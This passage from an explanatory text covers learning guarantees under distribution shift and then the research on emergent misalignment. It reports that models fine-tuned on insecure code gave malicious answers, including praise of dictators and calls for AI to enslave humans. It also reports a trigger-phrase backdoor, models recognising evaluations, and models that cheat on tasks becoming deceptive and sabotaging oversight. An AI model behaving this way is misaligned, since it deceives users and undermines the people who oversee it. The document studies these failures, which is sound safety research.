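Each round sets aside more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The error guarantee holds because the true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. At the first office, the payment rule would be a rival to the stranger-and-link rule once invoices from hijacked accounts made up more than ε of the batch. The filter would abstain on those invoices and could pass them to the staff.

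The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h chooses the new inputs, but requires a lot of data. For a points system on all twenty features, with 10,000 labelled messages and 10,000 new ones, the theorem limits mistakes to 24.6 per cent of the new mail. With 99 per cent confidence, the filter also abstains on at most 24.6 per cent of ordinary messages. With a million of each, both limits are about 3 per cent. These limits shrink roughly as 1/√n, compared with 1/n in ordinary realisable learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method does much better.

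There is no useful limit on how often the filter abstains on new kinds of mail. The labelling rule must also stay the same and belong to the class. If the best rule is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs in both settings, no method can in general keep the combined rate of mistakes and abstentions much below 10 per cent, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstentions can fall unfairly on groups that are rare in the training data, such as people with dark skin in some collections of faces.

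In a small experiment, a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters was given a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm abstained mostly on the capitals and was highly accurate on the rest.

If Rejectron were applied exactly to a large neural network, however, it would abstain on everything new, for the same reason that G can reach 100 per cent in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. To avoid this, it would have to be limited to rivals that training might plausibly produce, and nobody has a precise description of those.

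### How far the tests reach

Recent work has extended these methods, but they are still far from applying to large networks. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) still covers only a single halfspace and compares the data's moments with a Gaussian's. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) aims for efficiently certifiable guarantees for networks, but extending them to language models would require finding a suitable assumption about text. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) presents "testable algorithms" as a general framework and lists uses beyond learning, such as estimating the number of triangles in a graph.

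An efficient test could still only check data that already exist. Even if this month's mail passes, a thief could guess a password next month. The office could test every new batch before filtering it, which would work for a spam filter but not for an agent that has to act before the batch is complete. Testing by batch would also be too late if the first unfamiliar input led to an irreversible mistake.

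A capable model may also detect differences between testing and deployment that a simple test misses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Matching moments guarantee similar performance only for simple classes of rules, so a large network could behave well on every evaluation and badly elsewhere by using a feature of the input that the moments do not capture.

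### Emergent misalignment

People also make informal assumptions about how training generalises, such as that training a model on a narrow task mainly changes how it performs that task and similar ones. In early 2025 Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues found an exception, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers recommended crimes, praised dictators or proposed that AI should enslave humans. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describe the main comparisons.

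| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4o) | almost none |
| 6,000 insecure answers | 20% on a few selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| The same requests with secure answers | none |
| The same insecure answers, requested for teaching | none |
| 500 insecure answers | few |
| Insecure answers only after a trigger phrase | only when the trigger is present |

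The teaching comparison is the most informative, because the answers were identical and only the apparent reason for writing them changed. The team also compared the insecure-code model with a *jailbroken* model, one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, but it also gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often.

The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Before publication, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the respondents rated the actual results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence that the results were unexpected than recollections gathered afterwards, when a result can seem obvious.

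An input test like the one described above would not have given a useful warning. It would have rejected the insecure-code model, because questions about boredom or history look nothing like requests for code. But it would also have rejected the harmless secure-code model, which was trained on the same requests.

### How general the effect is

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the effect after training on insecure code had caused it.

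More realistic training sometimes had milder effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

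A single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can hide which behaviours changed (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). A position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences. It classified 5.9 per cent of coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. Another study had measured 4.0 per cent after training on insecure code. Low rates of misalignment are therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred malice from its training data.

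### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could fit the insecure-code data by writing bad code and behaving normally otherwise. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Wang and colleagues found support for this in reinforcement learning, where rewarding bad advice still produced broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

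This fits the simplicity bias described earlier if we measure simplicity by how little the pretrained model has to change. Pretraining may already have produced a representation of a malicious character. Making that character more active could then take a smaller change than adding an exception that applies only to code.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation in GPT-4o's internal activations and found several features that they associate with misaligned characters. Strengthening one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination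 and characters who do harm.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model the same text after a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and recorded how its activations differed. Removing these differences throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the differences to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

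This is good evidence that the structure matters in that model, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The teaching comparison did not reproduce either. Models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained on insecure code. Nadaf also found that the pretraining loss curves about seven times as steeply in these directions as in random ones, so unusual flatness does not explain why the model moves along them so easily.

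Li and colleagues reject the explanation in terms of characters. They measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, and found that closer questions received more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and malicious answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect. The researchers averaged over groups of questions and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation, so −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one question. The measure ranks questions by risk, but does not predict from the training data alone whether fine-tuning will cause misalignment.

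*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily to the same kind of task than to the same topic. A model that learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to summarise a medical text badly. Li and colleagues also reported that the spread is uneven. A theory that predicted only a switch to an evil character would not predict this pattern.

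### What a theory would have had to assume

A small Bayesian model shows what someone would have needed to know about pretraining data to predict the result. Suppose a language model has learned from its pretraining text that an author may be careful, broadly malicious, or malicious only when writing code. Suppose also that a careful author includes an undisclosed security flaw in 5 per cent of answers, and that the other two types do so in 50 per cent.

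Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of either malicious type against the careful one by ten. Even if the odds for each started at one in a million, six examples would make each as likely as the careful author. But the two malicious types predict the training data equally well, so no number of examples changes the odds between them. If broadly malicious authors were ten times as common as the other malicious type in the pretraining text, they would still be ten times as likely after 6,000 examples. When a user asks for insecure code for teaching, a careful author would write it too, so the answer doesn't change the odds between the careful and malicious types.

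The calculation agrees with the main comparison and the teaching control, but it greatly overestimates the effect. It gives the broadly malicious author a probability of about 91 per cent after a dozen examples. In the experiment, 500 examples had little effect, and even 6,000 produced misaligned answers at most a fifth of the time. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes a similar gap in the *persona selection model*, which explains fine-tuning as choosing among characters learned in pretraining but does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

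To foresee emergent misalignment, a theorist would therefore have had to make two assumptions. The first is that, in the pretraining text, people who secretly write harmful code are more often harmful in general than harmful only in code. The second is that fine-tuning strengthens patterns the model already has more easily than it builds a narrow exception. Researchers could in principle check the first assumption by examining a corpus, but checking the second requires experiments like Nadaf's.

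Experiments that change the pretraining data give mixed results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on tasks became misaligned more broadly. Training them on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour removed the broader effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed how the pretraining text discussed AI, but all four of its models still became misaligned after each of three kinds of fine-tuning. These results are compatible if broad misalignment depends on the association between a particular act and other bad behaviour, and not on how favourably the text portrays AI.

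Askin and colleagues could control the association directly by training a small network from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two coherent answers, and they designated one as misaligned. Including more misaligned answers in pretraining made misalignment spread further from a hard task. But misalignment also spread more broadly from tasks the network had learned well, so the frequency of bad behaviour in the pretraining data is not enough to predict the spread.

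A developer might accept predictions that don't rest on a theory. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on given data would noticeably increase a particular failure, such as deception. Leading language models did little better than chance when asked directly, even though emergent misalignment was well known by then. The best method combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with how often each failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. It was right 69.7 per cent of the time on a test set where half the cases went wrong. Data from earlier runs may help little with a failure that nobody has yet thought to measure.
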